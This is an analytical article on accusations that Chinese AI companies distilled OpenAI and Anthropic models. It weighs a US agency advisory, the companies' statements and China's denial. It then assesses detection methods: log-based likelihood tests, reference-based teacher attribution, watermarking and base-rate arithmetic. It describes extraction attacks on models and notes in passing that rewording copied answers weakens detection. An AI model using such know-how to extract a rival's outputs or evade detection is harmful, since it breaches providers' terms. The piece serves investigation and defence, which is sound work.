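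OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", a careful description of what it could learn from its logs. Johnson notes that the post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specified that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller.

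*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, describes an experiment from the same update in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. This is evidence that hidden reasoning is valuable to a rival, but it doesn't show that any particular rival used it.

许 also reports that the classifier that blocks extraction attempts has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, meaning that it mistakenly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests. This rate does not measure how often an accusation against a released model would be wrong.

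### The agencies' claims about training

The most explicit claims about training come from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, in a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, and name both teacher and student models. For example, they say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

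The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot present these links as findings without describing the logs, documents or tests behind them. Intelligence agencies may have evidence they can't publish, such as intercepted messages. They may also have relied on the companies' own records. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation. The advisory and the companies' statements may therefore not be independent.

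The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but some of the dates don't seem to fit. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before the release of Claude 3.7 (February 2025), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). DeepSeek published updated versions of both models later in 2025, and some of the newer models on the list could have contributed to those. However, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the alleged period ended. This may be only loose drafting, but anyone testing the claim would first need to know which version of R1 it concerns.

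The list for Moonshot has 18 entries, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, whose weights anyone can download. If Moonshot used that many teachers, each would have supplied only part of its training data. Most detection experiments used students of a single teacher, which are easier to identify.

### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

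The second point is not really in dispute, since Anthropic and the agencies both call distillation legitimate in itself. They object to companies doing it without permission. The ministry's complaint about factual grounds is somewhat convincing against the claims about training, because the public has seen little of the evidence for them. It is less convincing against Anthropic's claims about collection, which include figures and grounds for each company.

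DeepSeek denied in 2025, before these accusations, that R1 had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. That denial does not cover the claim about Claude. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, but its article, by Johnson, contains no response.

### What the request logs could still prove

A company that collected a rival's answers didn't necessarily train a released model on them. It may have used them to evaluate its own model, or to train one it later abandoned. The agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. That use would generate a lot of traffic without any training.

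None of the accusers seems to have published a p-value or a measured error rate for a suspect model. Anthropic's February statement, for example, contains no statistical test of this kind. But several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can compute the probability those models assign to a text. If the accusers kept the answers their own models gave, they may therefore be able to run a good test, even on unwatermarked text.

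For each logged prompt, the owner could generate a second answer with the same version of the teacher and the same settings, then check which answer has the higher probability under the suspect. If the suspect had no contact with the logged answer, the two answers are exchangeable, because both are random draws from the same model. Ignoring ties, the logged answer then wins with probability ½, and the number of wins over $n$ independent prompts has a binomial distribution. With 10,000 prompts, the win rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 52% would be four standard deviations above chance ($p\approx0.00003$).

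The null hypothesis of this test is unusually close to the denial the accused would want to make. A suspect that resembles Claude because of web text or shared training data should favour both answers equally. Rejecting the null would show that answers given to these accounts had reached the suspect, possibly through a third party. The teacher's random sampling plays the same role as a secret watermark key, but requires no advance planning.

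The test needs the exact prompts and answers, the old version of the teacher and its original settings. It could also miss many real students, since a similar comparison by Sander and colleagues failed when the student had trained on only a small share of the logged answers. Rewording the answers before training would probably weaken the signal too.

### Reference-based results for QwQ, R1 and gpt-oss

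Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, tested models whose teachers are unknown. Their reference-based method measures how much better a suspect model predicts each candidate teacher's answers than an earlier checkpoint does. They used two collections of prompts and their pool of ten candidate teachers, excluding close relatives of the suspect.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025, with QwQ-32B-Preview from November 2024 as the reference. DeepSeek-R1, released between the two, ranked first on both prompt collections, well ahead of the next candidate. Rawat and colleagues say this raises the possibility that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs.

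This case suits the method fairly well, because the reference is close to the suspect and the method correctly ranked R1 first as the teacher of seven public models. But those seven models differed from their references mainly because of training on R1's answers, whereas Alibaba could have made many other changes in four months. More reinforcement learning on long reasoning might have brought QwQ-32B closer to R1 without any copying. Alibaba could also have picked up R1's answers from the web or from datasets that others had published. Even direct training on R1 would not have breached DeepSeek's licence for R1, which allows it.

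The result for R1 is harder to interpret. With DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the reference, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview both ranked near the top. The reference is an older and far smaller model that doesn't produce long reasoning, so the comparison covers almost everything DeepSeek changed in about a year. Learning to reason at length would probably improve R1's predictions of both candidates' outputs. QwQ-32B-Preview may also have learned from o1's outputs, in which case a student of either would resemble both.

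DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1, would be a closer reference, but its web data already contained answers from OpenAI's models, so some of their influence would cancel out. An older reference model is less likely to have been trained on the teacher's text but differs from the suspect in more ways. The score alone can't show which problem is worse.

Three of the candidates, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120B, came out after QwQ-32B and the original R1, so neither model can have been trained on their outputs. Their scores therefore provide a partial check. If one of them scored nearly as high as the leading candidate, the leading candidate's score could also come from resemblance without copying.

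Rawat and colleagues also examined gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, and reported new evidence that it may have been distilled. They considered Llama, QwQ, Claude, R1, o1, and o3 as possible teachers. A link to o1 or o3 would be unremarkable, since OpenAI owns those too. For gpt-oss-120B, they suggest using the smaller gpt-oss-20B as a reference. If OpenAI trained both on the same teacher's outputs, the comparison would cancel out much of that teacher's influence, and another candidate could rank first.

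The researchers call all three studies a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions". Their method assumes a single teacher and supervised fine-tuning as the last stage of training, but developers may use several teachers at different stages. If the leading models have learned from one another, a high score for one candidate could also reflect the influence of a related model that was not among the candidates.

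### Watermarks on newer text

Owners will have better evidence for models trained on more recent text. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. They also note that new regulation encourages watermarking. The EU's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Under the Act's original timetable, this requirement was to take effect in August 2026.

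If a rival trains on this text, Anthropic can later test whether the rival's model is independent of the secret key. Rejecting independence would show that the model was trained on marked Claude text, even if the developer had deleted the dataset, but it would not show who collected the text. As more companies watermark their models, more innocent developers will have some marked text in their web data. This is unlikely to matter much while the share is tiny, because a model trained on that data will barely pick up the watermark. A public dataset made entirely of Claude's answers would be a bigger problem, because an innocent developer could fine-tune on it without querying Claude.

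A student model could not have learned any trace of the watermark from text that Anthropic served before it began marking, because the words in that text did not depend on the key. Claude Fable 5, the alleged teacher of Kimi K3, came out in June 2026, and the other Claude models on the agencies' lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot are older. A watermark test on R1, Kimi K2 or Kimi K3 would therefore provide no evidence about those allegations. A negative result for a model released in 2027 would also be ambiguous, because its developer could have trained it on unmarked Claude text from before the change.

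A provider can also comply with the law by using a watermark that student models barely learn to reproduce. A watermark on the visible answers doesn't help identify a student trained on extracted reasoning, unless the reasoning is watermarked too.

The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. A company could also mark those responses with a separate key when altering them, which would leave more specific evidence.

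### How much a positive result should count

Suppose that an investigator has a list of suspects and thinks, before any test, that 10% of them trained on the owner's outputs. If a test has power $\beta$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$, the probability that a flagged suspect is a real student is

$$\frac{0.1\,\beta}{0.1\,\beta+0.9\,\alpha}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 suspects, of which 100 are real students. The first row uses the best result for Watermark Basin Alignment, 79% power at a nominal 0.1% false-positive rate. The second uses the result for reference-based detection with teachers absent from the calibration data, where the method found 13 of 19 students and produced five false positives in 19 trials.

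| Test | Students flagged | Innocent models flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark Basin Alignment | 79 | 0.9 | 99% |
| Reference-based detection | 68 | 237 | 22% |

The two tests have similar power, so nearly all of the difference comes from the false-positive rate. If the watermark test's power fell to 5%, a flag would still be correct 85% of the time, though the test would miss 95 of the 100 students.

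These rates come from particular experiments and may not apply to a commercial model. The 79% is for small students of one teacher, trained only on mathematics with the easiest watermark setting and tested on similar questions. The 0.1% is an average over the keys the owner might have drawn. If the owner's actual key had a rate of 1%, flags would be correct 90% of the time. If the test also detected only 5% of students, they would be correct 36% of the time. The 0.1% also covers only models that had no contact with marked text, so the model of a developer who innocently used a public dataset of Claude's answers would count as a student.

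The 22% is even less certain. The method made five false calls in 19 trials, so its true false-call rate could be anywhere from 9% to 51%, and the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 46% to 13%. The trials also didn't include any models trained without another model's answers. Even for teachers represented in the calibration data, where the method made no false calls, the true false-call rate could be almost 15%, and then only about a third of the flags would be correct.

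The result also depends on the starting probability, which request logs can change. If an investigator concluded from the logs that a suspect had an 80% chance of being a student, a flag from the weaker test would raise this to about 91%. That calculation is valid only if the test provides new information. If the investigator suspected the model because it wrote like Claude, a test based on writing style would partly count the same evidence twice.
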